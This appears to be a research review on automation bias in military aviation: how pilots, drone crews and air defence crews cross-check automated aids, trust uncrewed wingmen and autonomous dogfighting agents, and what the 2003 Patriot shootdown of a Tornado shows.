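People probably put their effort into whatever they expect to defend. A person who has to defend their response time can respond fastest by pressing the button the aid names, since reading the gauge first adds a delay. Someone who has to defend their tracking will watch the target, which leaves less time for the gauges. Neither has gained a reason to cross-check. Similarly, a squadron that debriefs its crews only on reaching the target on time and holding formation could be very strict without getting any more engine checks.

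The result may not carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots already answer for their flying every day, so an extra instruction from an experimenter may have changed little.

Accountability might also matter more when an aid is often wrong. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 undergraduates performed a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless they were held accountable. But an aircraft fire warning that was wrong 40% of the time would not stay in service, so the experiment is weak evidence about warnings that almost never fail.

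### Training with an aid that fails

The students Skitka tested made many errors even though they had been warned that the aid could fail. Explaining automation bias reduced only their commission errors. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) let people experience the failures instead.

Twenty-four engineering students in Berlin took part in the experiment, but one was excluded for not following the instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life support system while doing two smaller tasks. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

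The experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid then worked perfectly for half of them but failed to announce two of the ten faults for the others. To make sure that these other students noticed, the experimenters had them record every fault and told them how many they had detected.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid failed to announce the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the last, and handled the rest correctly.

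| | Trained with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 19.06 | 14.43 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The percentages for the first unannounced fault are consistent with 2 of 11 students against 8 of 10. That is a large effect, but the groups are too small to estimate its size precisely. The difference had almost disappeared by the second unannounced fault. Experiencing one failure during the test seems to have had the same effect on the second group as the training had on the first.

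Seventeen of the 23 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Every student had worked through at least two unannounced faults by then, so this isn't a clean comparison of trained and untrained people. The first nine faults provide a better comparison and also show no difference, as both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by the Berlin group that found the reverse pattern. When the aid gave false diagnoses in training, people later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. People apparently learn about each function of an aid separately.

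A pilot who practises with false fire alerts would probably check the next fire alert more carefully, but might pay no more attention to the gauges while the display is blank. Simulator instructors would therefore have to include both false alerts and faults that trigger no alert. A session in which every engine fire sets off the correct alert might even encourage complacency.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied how long the effect of a false diagnosis lasts. They tested 88 engineering students in a newer version of the simulation. The aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session for half of the students. Every student then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

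Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4%). This comparison is based on only 11 errors, and the difference is borderline significant in an exact test (p ≈ 0.05). The number of correct diagnoses before the final failure, 5 or 20, made no significant difference.

The early failure also reduced the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Across the longer sessions, they opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. So trust and cross-checking can change independently. But the longest sessions lasted two hours, so they can't show whether a false alert in a simulator would still affect a pilot's checks six months later.

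The size of the benefit is also hard to predict. In the Berlin group's earlier experiments with this simulation, between 20% and 75% of people followed a wrong diagnosis after a run of correct ones. How many of these errors training can prevent depends on where in that range a trained military crew would start.

### Looking at a reading without taking it in

Reichenbach and colleagues stopped each session as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who had accepted it, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not report the readings correctly, including three who said that the nitrogen flow was normal when the reading they had just opened was far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not give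 a clear reason.

Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

The airline pilots who remembered false signs of fire may also have looked at their gauges inattentively, but nobody recorded where they looked. The Berlin computer recorded every click, which shows that these students opened the readings but not that they read them. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) lists such inattentive looks as a cause of commission errors, along with incomplete checks and a decision to discount the evidence.

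Ordering pilots to check the gauges can't prevent errors by those who have already checked them without taking in the reading. A pilot probably has to do something with the reading. In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at one large airline about how they cope with automation. Several had come up with their own method, which was to say each change of autopilot mode aloud, or to point to the display and read it. Some did it so that the other pilot would look as well. Bhana argues that speaking turns an automatic action into a conscious one.

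That is plausible, but the survey recorded what pilots said they do and didn't measure errors. One of the airline's check pilots told Bhana that most of the pilots he flew with "do not back up the automation with raw data".

### Advice about ice on the wing or tail

Displays can also change how people use an aid. The best evidence from pilots concerns icing. Ice on either the wing or the tailplane can make the aircraft stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power if the ice is on the wing, but pulls back and retracts the flaps if it is on the tailplane. A pilot can't see the tailplane from the cockpit and has to judge from how the aircraft handles, so an aid that identifies the problem could be very useful.

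Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested two displays for pilots dealing with icing in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). Of the 27 pilots who flew simulated approaches in icing conditions, nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it.

The stall rate was 30% without an aid. It fell to 18% when the aid's advice was correct and rose to 89% when the advice was wrong.

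These figures can be used to estimate how accurate the aid would have to be. If it is right in a proportion *r* of cases, the expected stall rate is

18*r* + 89(1 − *r*) percent.

If the aid were right about 83% of the time, pilots using it would stall at the same 30% rate as pilots with no aid. If it were right less often, they would stall more often than unaided pilots. If it were right 95% of the time, the stall rate would be about 22%. These estimates assume that the cases in which the aid was wrong were otherwise no harder than the rest, and that pilots would respond to a 95% accurate aid as they did to the one tested.

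Not all of those stalls reflect automation bias. The pilots had little time and only indirect evidence against the aid, so following it may often have been their best choice. Some of the harm came from the type of stall, which the wrong recovery makes worse.

Wrong advice did more harm on the command display than on the status display. A pilot told only that there is ice on the tail, as on a status display, still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended status displays wherever an aid is not perfectly reliable.

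That recommendation is uncertain. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied the icing problem again and did not reproduce the difference between the two displays. The original difference came from two groups of nine pilots, so it may have been chance. There is much stronger evidence that wrong advice can leave pilots worse off than no advice.

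McGuirl and Sarter mainly wanted to know whether pilots would use the aid better if they could see its confidence level. They point out that pilots usually know only a system's overall reliability. A pilot who knows that an aid is right nine times out of ten still can't tell whether it is right in a given case.

Thirty instructor pilots flew a series of approaches in a motion simulator with an automated aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw continual updates on its confidence. Those who saw the updates had fewer stalls and judged the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working, which can help a pilot recover from a commission error.

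A confidence display is useful only if the system estimates its own accuracy well. If a damaged sensor sends a steady false signal, a fire warning might appear with high confidence. But a confidence display could help with omission errors in a way that a simple alert can't. If the system lost contact with a sensor, the display would show lower confidence even when there was no alert, giving the pilot a reason to check the gauges. The icing experiments did not test this use.

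### A crew procedure for the fire warning

These findings and those on crews suggest how two pilots might handle the fire alert described at the start of the report. The procedure below is an untested inference from the evidence, and a crew would have to fit it within the aircraft's approved fire drill.

Suppose the captain is flying the twin-engined transport, the co-pilot is monitoring, and a loadmaster can see both engines. The alert shows a fire in the right engine.

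1. The captain says "fire warning", without naming an engine, and keeps the aircraft climbing safely. Neither pilot touches the fuel controls yet.
2. The co-pilot asks the loadmaster to look at both engines and describe them, without saying which one has the warning.
3. The co-pilot reads four gauges aloud: exhaust temperature, oil pressure, fuel flow and vibration. For each gauge, the co-pilot gives the left engine's number and then the right engine's.
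4. The co-pilot says whether the readings fit a fire, do not fit one, or leave it unclear. The captain has given no opinion so far.
5. The captain looks at the right engine's exhaust temperature, gives a view and decides.
6. If the decision is to shut down, the co-pilot puts a hand on the right engine's fuel control and names it. The captain confirms that it is the correct one before the co-pilot moves it.

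The loadmaster comes first because looking out of the window takes time and is the only check that doesn't depend on the aircraft's sensors. Asking about both engines keeps the alert from influencing the answer. In Cymek's inspection experiments, the second person showed no sign of loafing when they could not see the first person's decision.

The pilots can't be independent in that way, since both have seen the alert, but they can keep their conclusions to themselves for a few seconds. Whoever speaks second will have heard the other's opinion. It seems better for the junior pilot to speak first, because the Apache pilots gave more weight to experienced colleagues than to young ones. If the co-pilot were flying, the captain would read out the numbers, but the co-pilot would still give the first opinion.

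Calling out a number is better than saying "normal" because a pilot can glance at a gauge and say "normal" without taking in the reading. A pilot could also recite an expected number, but the captain can compare it with the gauge, and the voice recorder will preserve it for the debriefing.

Normal readings can't rule out a fire, because a fire in the space around the engine may leave the exhaust temperature and oil pressure unchanged for a while. The operator and manufacturer therefore need to decide in advance what the crew does when the gauges and the alert disagree. Ignoring a real fire is much worse than acting on a false alert, so a sensible rule would be to treat the fire as real if the loadmaster sees smoke, any gauge is abnormal, or the crew still can't tell after checking all the readings.

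The pause is a disadvantage in every real fire, because a long discussion of gauges could delay cutting off the fuel, as interruptions did in the St. Louis accident. A trial of the procedure would have to include both real fires and false alerts, and measure how long crews took to cut off the fuel and how many healthy engines they shut down. It would also need a comparison group of pilots flying alone.

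None of these steps helps if the engine is burning and the display stays blank, because nothing prompts the crew to begin them. Crews also need checks that they start without the aid. One of Bhana's airline pilots runs through a short list of checks whenever the aircraft changes course, speed or altitude. A crew could add an engine check at the same moments. One named pilot would read the gauges aloud, so that it is clear whose check it is, and the pilots would swap roles at each waypoint. Debriefing each pilot's checks separately would give them the individual feedback that restored effort in the Berlin pairs, and would hold them accountable for looking at the gauges rather than for timing or smooth flying.

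Smaller crews would get less from the procedure. An Apache has no loadmaster, and its front-seater may have to stop using a targeting sensor to read engine data. An F-16 pilot flying alone can read the gauges aloud, which might help with inattentive looking, and can ask another pilot in the formation, without mentioning a fire, to describe the aircraft. But nobody else can give a separate opinion on the readings.

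## Uncrewed wingmen and other machine team-mates

An F-16 pilot flying alone may one day supervise several uncrewed wingmen. The pilot would then cross-check the machines' work for errors.

### Four aircraft and one pilot

A wingman's engine readings reach the pilot only if the data link carries them and somebody has designed a display for them. Even then, the pilot has to find time to read them.

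Suppose a pilot can spare 12 seconds in every minute for the wingmen, and needs six seconds to read one aircraft's engine page. With one wingman, the pilot can read the page every 30 seconds. With four, the pilot can read each page only every two minutes, and would miss a fault that shows for 30 seconds about three times in four. Moray didn't want researchers to call this kind of miss complacency, because the pilot is working just as hard in both cases and has no time for more checks.

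The pilot may also need to check the wingman's systems at a different rate, because nobody is aboard it. If the pilot misses a fire in its engine, the aircraft and perhaps the mission could be lost, so it may be sensible to check that engine less often than one's own. This doesn't apply to the wingman's weapons or its distance from other aircraft, where an error could kill somebody.

The pilot also loses some informal signs of trouble. A human wingman who is unsure can say so, or may sound hesitant without saying so. Software shows uncertainty only if its designers have built it to estimate and display how likely it is to be wrong. Otherwise, an uncrewed wingman with a failing sensor may send a wrong position that looks the same as a correct one.

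### What the aircraft do on their own

In 2022, the Air Force's scientific advisers described Collaborative Combat Aircraft as cheaper than crewed aircraft and able to carry out high-level orders by themselves, according to *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025). For example, a pilot might order a wingman to search an area for radars and leave its route, speed and height to the software.

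Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) gives Fury, built by the defence company Anduril, as an example of a prototype. Fury and a competing aircraft from General Atomics both first flew in 2025. In Australia, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat has been flying since 2021.

The Belfer Center argues that such aircraft still need a "human-in-the-loop", which usually means that a person has authority over some decision. But a pilot can have that authority without the time or the raw data to check what the software recommends.

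The US Navy's plans were at an earlier stage when Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, who teaches strike fighter tactics, discussed them in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen By Actually Flying With Them*. He argued that naval aviators must be able to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones. This target doesn't account for how well the drone performs. If a drone misidentifies radars twice as often as a human wingman, pilots should trust it less for that job.

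### Trust in human wingmen

Pilots also trust some human wingmen more than others. Researchers asked 74 operational F-16 pilots, who averaged 1,700 flight hours, how much they agreed that they would trust each of three kinds of human wingman. The pilots trusted an unfamiliar, inexperienced wingman least, an unfamiliar but experienced one more, and a familiar, experienced one most. Both differences were statistically significant.

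The pilots were judging one-line descriptions, so some may simply have put them in the order that seemed sensible. None of the three questions included a drone. The survey is most useful as a warning about how to test one. If researchers compare a new drone with a colleague the pilot has flown with for years, the colleague has the advantage of familiarity and experience. Comparing the drone with a human stranger would be fairer.

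Flying with drones would make them more familiar, as the TWZ headline recommends. It would also give pilots many hours with a system that nearly always works, which is how complacency develops. A software update could then change the behavior of every drone in the squadron overnight, and hours flown with the old version might justify little trust in the new one.

### One unreliable aircraft among four

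When one of several machines makes mistakes, people may lose trust in the others too, which researchers call the pull-down effect. Joseph Lyons, who also led the studies of trust in Auto GCAS, and colleagues tested for this effect in fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* PsyPost describes the study's design.

Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. In each scenario they monitored four Collaborative Combat Aircraft for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable aircraft, while in the other two all the aircraft worked perfectly.

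The presence of an unreliable aircraft increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones. The researchers had given some of the aircraft different names and apparent capabilities to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately, but it made no significant difference.

Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a moderate pull-down effect. If the researchers compared one average difference per pilot, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. Lyons told PsyPost that the sample was small and that other researchers needed to repeat the study.

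The experimenters had also told the pilots to look for errors, so the study measured what pilots think of a machine after watching it closely. It can't show whether they would notice the error during an hour of other work.

When one aircraft makes a mistake, it is sometimes right to trust the other three less. Suppose all four run the same software, with a 10% chance of a fault that makes each aircraft misidentify a certain radar half the time. Without the fault, each misidentifies it 2% of the time. Before the mission, the chance that any given aircraft will get it wrong is about 7%. Once one aircraft has done so, the probability of a shared fault rises to 74%, and the chance that the next aircraft will make the same mistake rises to about 37%.

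In that case the pilot should trust all four less, whereas if a bird had damaged one aircraft's antenna, the pilot should lose trust only in that aircraft. So pilots need to know why an aircraft went wrong before they can decide whether to trust the others less.

### Advice from the wingmen's sensors

Scielzo and Lin gave participants a way to check their drones' reports. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience flew an F-16 simulator and directed four drones from a tablet. On each mission to suppress enemy air defences, they had to decide which of five radar signals came from real targets and which from decoys.

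The tablet combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each signal. A score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could open each drone's data to check the score, and after each decision they received a report on whether they had been right.

Each person flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. The recommendations were good throughout one mission, bad throughout another, changed from good to bad in a third, and changed from bad to good in the fourth. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet as they flew.

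Average trust was 3.82 in the two missions with good or initially good recommendations, and 2.37 in the other two. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust for the rest of the mission. If so, crews might keep trusting a wingman that performs well at first and then has a sensor fail.

The evidence for anchoring is weaker than the evidence that bad advice lowers trust. According to the text, the mission that started well had three good recommendations out of five and the one that started badly had two, so the order wasn't the only difference. The paper's schedule of missions also contradicts the text, because it shows bad recommendations throughout the mission that supposedly started well. The text fits the trust ratings better, so the schedule probably has two missions swapped. But the conclusion about first impressions depends on whether the text or the schedule is right.

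Participants who gave higher trust ratings after a mission had identified more signals correctly (a correlation of 0.41). Good recommendations would have raised both trust and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that trust made participants more accurate.

The feedback probably helped participants adjust their trust, but a pilot over hostile territory may not learn for hours, if ever, whether a target was a decoy. Scielzo and Lin report how often participants followed the recommendations, but not how often they opened the individual drones' data, which would have measured complacency more directly. Their employer, the simulator company CAE, paid for the study, which was partly meant to validate a trust scale from their earlier work.

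### Trust measurements from autonomous dogfights

The US defence research agency DARPA has studied trust in a machine that flies the pilot's own aircraft. An AI agent beat a skilled fighter pilot in simulation during DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. The agency's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme then put AI agents in control of a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16.

A human pilot sat in the cockpit for safety. Officials told Breaking Defense (2024) that the AI agents had performed well, but would not give a win-loss ratio. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the safety pilots could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. This is an encouraging sign of how well the agents flew, but weak evidence of how well an ordinary pilot would supervise one, because a safety pilot is there to watch the machine, while a fighter pilot would have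 a battle to run.

SoarTech, which won a contract for ACE's trust research, says the programme aims to increase operators' trust in combat autonomy. More trust helps only if pilots trust the system too little. SoarTech's Glenn Taylor made this point in a talk on dogfighting autonomy. In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, Taylor (2022) noted that calibration sometimes requires telling the user to trust the system less.

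Taylor used a definition of miscalibrated trust, from work by Okamura and Yamada, that compares three probabilities:

- *P*(man) is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand.
- *P*(auto) is the chance that the automation would succeed.
- *P*(trust) is the pilot's estimate of *P*(auto).

The pilot over-trusts the automation if *P*(trust) > *P*(man) > *P*(auto), and under-trusts it if *P*(trust) < *P*(man) < *P*(auto).

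For example, suppose a pilot would win 60% of dogfights by hand and believes the automation would win 80%. If it would actually win only 50%, the pilot over-trusts it, because handing over the aircraft lowers the chance of winning. If the automation would win 70% and the pilot believes it would win 95%, the pilot isn't over-trusting it by this definition, because handing over is still the better choice. But that pilot may check the automation far too rarely. The definition therefore helps in deciding whether the pilot or the automation should fly, but is much less useful for deciding how often the pilot should check the automation. It also fits uncrewed wingmen badly, because one pilot can't fly four of them by hand.

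Taylor's team built virtual reality displays to help pilots judge the automation. One showed whether the automation assessed the aircraft as on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, and another showed the automation's estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the first display useful, though some wanted it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was difficult to compute. The automation also revised its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the displays down for people to follow them. These are early reactions, and Taylor does not say how many pilots were involved.

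Researchers from the University of Iowa and Collins Aerospace, both partners in SoarTech's ACE work, took measurements in flight. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) had nine evaluation pilots fly nine dogfight scenarios in which an autonomous agent controlled the aircraft while the pilot monitored it and carried out a separate mission management task.

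The researchers treated whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's workload as possible signs of trust, and validated these measures against questionnaires. But a pilot may stop cross-checking either because they trust the agent or because the other task has taken all their attention. Highland and colleagues left it to later work to establish whether the trust they measured was too high, too low or appropriate. The cross-checks may be more useful for studying complacency than the trust scores inferred from them.

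A later experiment, partly funded by ACE, tested a system meant to guide pilots' attention. In Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), pilots worked on combat tasks during live manoeuvres while an autonomous agent appeared to control the aircraft. With the attention calibration system, they performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The better performance is good news, but the increase in trust is harder to interpret, because a system that calibrates trust should also lower it when the agent flies badly.

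Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human–AI Trust* describes the hoped-for benefit as letting operators "multi-task with confidence". But a trusted autopilot that frees the pilot for other work creates the conditions under which people performed worst in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's 1993 experiments.

### Checking a robot's work

People sometimes put less effort into a check when they share it with another person. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people also do this when they share the check with a robot. The experiment took place in Berlin and did not involve aviation.

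Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Each image stayed blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with a mouse, so the computer could record how much of the board they had uncovered. Some students worked alone, while others searched boards that a robotic arm had supposedly already inspected, marking the defects in red.

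The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the task and 19 of the 24 in the last quarter, leaving five for the student to find.

| | Working alone | Working after the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Found, out of the five defects | 4.23 | 3.30 |
| Missed | 15% | 34% |

The students who followed the robot missed more than twice as many of these defects as the students working alone. Yet they uncovered about as much of each board, took about as long, and felt just as responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these students kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. The Berlin students who opened readings in the life support simulation but couldn't report them afterwards may have done the same.

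The published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. That is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, but a two-sided test would give about 0.06 or 0.07.

Students working after the robot may have been out of practice or have stopped expecting unmarked defects, rather than loafing. They hadn't met one until the last quarter of the session, whereas students working alone had been finding them throughout. The experiment also had no group with a human partner and none with ordinary software in place of the robot, so it can't show whether it mattered that the students thought of the robot as a partner.

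Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found an even smaller effect. People filled gift bags with coloured cotton balls as quickly and accurately with a robot as they did alone, though they tended to report less effort with the robot. The researchers chose a physical robot for the circuit board study because they expected people to respond to it more socially than to a program. Pilots may respond to a wingman more as they would to a program when it is several miles away and appears as a symbol on a screen.

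The robot and the student together still did well. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects (95%), while students working alone found about 80%. Students who followed the robot caught about two-thirds of the five defects it missed, so if they left its correct marks in place, each pair found about 94 defects (98%). A fully attentive person would have caught more, but the students' check was much better than none.

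### Crew resource management with a machine

Shively and colleagues propose extending crew resource management to automation, with communication in both directions. When choosing an airport for a medical emergency, for example, the pilot may have information about local hospitals that the automation lacks, and needs a way to enter it. In return, the automation should show its reasoning, the options it compared and its level of confidence.

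They also propose working agreements, which set out in advance who does what under which conditions. For example, automation might follow a route by itself until it detects a hazard, then prompt the pilot to confirm that it should continue.

A working agreement for a wingman's fire warning could require the software to send the pilot the engine readings along with the alert. If the readings were normal, the display would mark the warning as doubtful, and the wingman would fly towards a safe area while the pilot decided. The pilot would have some raw data without having to search for it. This would not help with a fire the software had failed to detect, unless the agreement also required regular readings when there was no alert.

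An agreement can also specify when the automation should alert the pilot. Shively and colleagues suggest that it propose a change of plan only when the difference in risk or cost passes a threshold, so that it doesn't overwhelm the pilot. If the threshold is too high, the pilot won't hear about some problems, but if it is too low, the pilot may start to ignore the messages, as the Apache back-seater did with commanders who commented on everything. Shively and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how a machine can get the attention of a pilot who isn't listening.

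Part of the proposal is for the automation to monitor signs such as the pilot's heart rate and gaze, and to take control in extreme cases such as incapacitation. The 74 F-16 pilots who rated human wingmen also answered questions about this kind of monitoring, and were moderately comfortable with it whether the system only measured their state or changed its own behaviour in response. But the questions didn't cover what sensors the pilots would wear or whether the data could end their careers.

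Shively and colleagues argue for their proposal but offer no experiment. The best support for it comes from studies of particular features. In McGuirl and Sarter's icing simulator, pilots who could see how an aid's confidence changed stalled less often, and Smith and Schnell's attention system improved performance. Neither study shows that pilots need to regard the machine as a team-mate to benefit.

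Critics of the word "team-mate" worry that it encourages pilots to rely on the machine more than is justified. A human colleague understands the mission's purpose, may notice that the pilot is confused, and can look at the situation independently. A pilot who expects the same from an uncrewed wingman might check it less. There is some evidence that people bring social habits to machines. Cymek and colleagues cite studies in which people were polite to computers, and one in which a robot's presence affected performance much as a person's did.

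That evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments changed only what people called the machine. In the circuit board study, the students with a robot team-mate also saw its red marks, and the marks alone could have caused the difference.

Explanations carry a better-documented risk. Students in Dzindolet's study relied more on an aid after learning why it might err, even when that reliance was unwarranted. Two-way communication has a similar weakness if the uncrewed wingman's explanation and its mistake come from the same faulty sensor. The pilot could ask several sensible questions and get consistent but wrong answers. A human wingman who looked across at the engine would add new evidence.

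For now, the case for giving wingmen team-mate features is stronger than the case for calling them team-mates. Designers can give a wingman a confidence display and a working agreement without telling pilots that it is a colleague. A simulator experiment could fairly easily test whether the name does any harm. Two groups of pilots would supervise identical wingmen, described to one group as team-mates and to the other as automated systems. The experimenters would count how often each group opened the raw data and how many faults each group missed.

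## Applying the cockpit findings to drone and air defence crews

A pilot who supervises uncrewed wingmen still sits in a cockpit, but the crew of a large drone sits in a ground station. An air defence crew sits at radar displays and decides which aircraft or missiles to shoot down. Both crews use automated aids and work in groups, but none of the experiments described so far tested them. Whether the findings apply to them depends on how closely their work resembles the experimental tasks.

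### What has to match

| Feature of the work | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time to decide | Someone with no time to cross-check can only accept or reject what the aid reports. |
| Independent raw data | A cross-check can't expose an error that has also corrupted the data used for the check. |
| Competing tasks | People missed far more failures when they had other work than when they only had to monitor. |
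| How often the aid fails | People who almost never see a failure get used to checking and finding nothing wrong. |
| Feedback after errors | Students who had experienced missed alarms in training were more likely to notice the next one. |
| Division of roles | A second person helps most if they have time to look and can see something the first can't. |
| Command hierarchy | The person who notices the error may have to persuade somebody senior to act on it. |

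Busy people look less often at a system that rarely fails, and this should happen at a radar console as well as in a cockpit. But the number of failures they miss depends on how busy they are, how long each failure stays visible and how much they have to lose. The Berlin group's error rates varied widely even on one simulated life support system, so nobody can apply a figure from that work to a missile battery.

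Official accident inquiries have a different weakness. They describe real crews under real pressure, but only when an error went uncaught. A crew involved in a shootdown could have caught 19 other wrong classifications, or it could never have seen another one. An inquiry can therefore show that a mechanism operated in a particular crew, but not how often this happens.

### Drone crews

Drone crews are the closest match to the transport pilots, because they also fly an aircraft and could receive the same engine fire alert. An MQ-9 Reaper's pilot and sensor operator both have other work that competes with the engine readings for their attention, so complacency should develop in the same way.

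Drone and air defence crews have long periods when little happens. People in the 1993 experiments monitored well when monitoring was their only task, but the sessions lasted 30 minutes, so they are weak evidence about a sensor operator in the sixth hour of watching a quiet road.

Drone crews differ most from transport crews in the raw data available to them. The pilot and sensor operator see the aircraft's condition on screens fed by the same software and data link, so some faults may be invisible to both. Suppose each independently misses 20% of the faults that appear on the screens. Together they miss only 4% of these. But if one fault in ten never appears correctly on any screen, the crew misses all of those too, which brings the total to 13.6% of all faults.

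A third person who was just as attentive would lower the total to 10.7%, and no number of extra people watching the same screens could bring it below 10%. A separate source of information, such as a second data link, a report from another aircraft or an air traffic controller's radar, would lower the total to 8.6% if it revealed half of the hidden faults to the original two people. These numbers are invented, but they show why a drone crew might gain more from another source of data than from another crew member.

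Drone crews may also have an unusual experience of failure because their data link can drop out. The loss is obvious, so a crew that has been through it several times has good reason to watch for it. That may not make the crew watch the engine more closely, because people seem to learn about each function of an aid separately. A crew could be alert to a lost link and still be complacent about all the data it receives while the link seems to be working.

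In the US Air Force, the pilot is normally an officer and the sensor operator an enlisted airman. This difference in rank could make it harder for the sensor operator to object than it is for an airline first officer. But a ground station has room for a supervisor, and a crew that doubts an engine reading can telephone an engineer. Someone who joins late and has not heard the crew's conclusion could give a more independent opinion than either of the two people who saw the alert.

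Drone crews should also be easier to study and debrief than crews in the air. A ground station can record what each screen showed, and an eye tracker can record where each person looked. Instructors could then give each crew member the individual feedback that restored effort in Cymek's pairs. To find out how much a sensor operator helps, researchers would still need to compare crews with pilots working alone, and include some faults that corrupt the readings on both sets of screens.

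### A British Tornado and a minute to decide

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides missiles to intercept them. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmitters. It appeared to be coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

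The crew checked the Tornado using Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system in which a radar site or aircraft sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft automatically replies. They received no reply, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The Patriot crew's check was much less independent than it may have seemed, because the computer had already counted the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. When the crew got no reply, they were seeing part of the evidence that had produced the symbol, like a pilot who checks a fire alert against a gauge connected to the same sensor.

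The battery's crew had few other sources of information. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely. Loading them might not have prevented it, because the Board's best explanation for why the Tornado didn't reply was a failed power supply, which could have disabled both modes.

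The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no data connection showing the wider air picture. The Board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The Tornado's crew also faced a silent failure. Ground staff had tested the encrypted IFF before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, and the crew had no other way to see that their aircraft wasn't replying. They therefore had no reason to use the procedures for returning without IFF. Like a pilot whose fire alert stays blank, they depended on a system that didn't report its own fault, but unlike the pilot, they had no gauge to check.

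The Air Chief Marshal who headed RAF Strike Command reviewed the inquiry and recommended that every aircraft cross-check its IFF after take-off by exchanging a query and reply with a controller. He also recommended changing the Tornado so that the cockpit warning worked for every kind of IFF failure.

### How much of it was automation bias

The Patriot crew followed a wrong classification, but several things would have led even a sceptical crew to the same decision. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, rather than only those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending towards its base happened to meet those criteria.

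Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past a battery, and the IFF on ten of them has failed. If the battery's criteria for identifying a missile match one in five of those ten, its display will show two false missiles. If the enemy also fires one real missile at the battery, the missile symbol will be right only one time in three. With criteria that matched one in 50 of the aircraft with failed IFF but still recognised the real missile, the symbol would be right about five times in six, even if the operators were no more careful.

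Doctrine also encouraged the crew to fire. The Board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising general kinds of threat and gave little attention to false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

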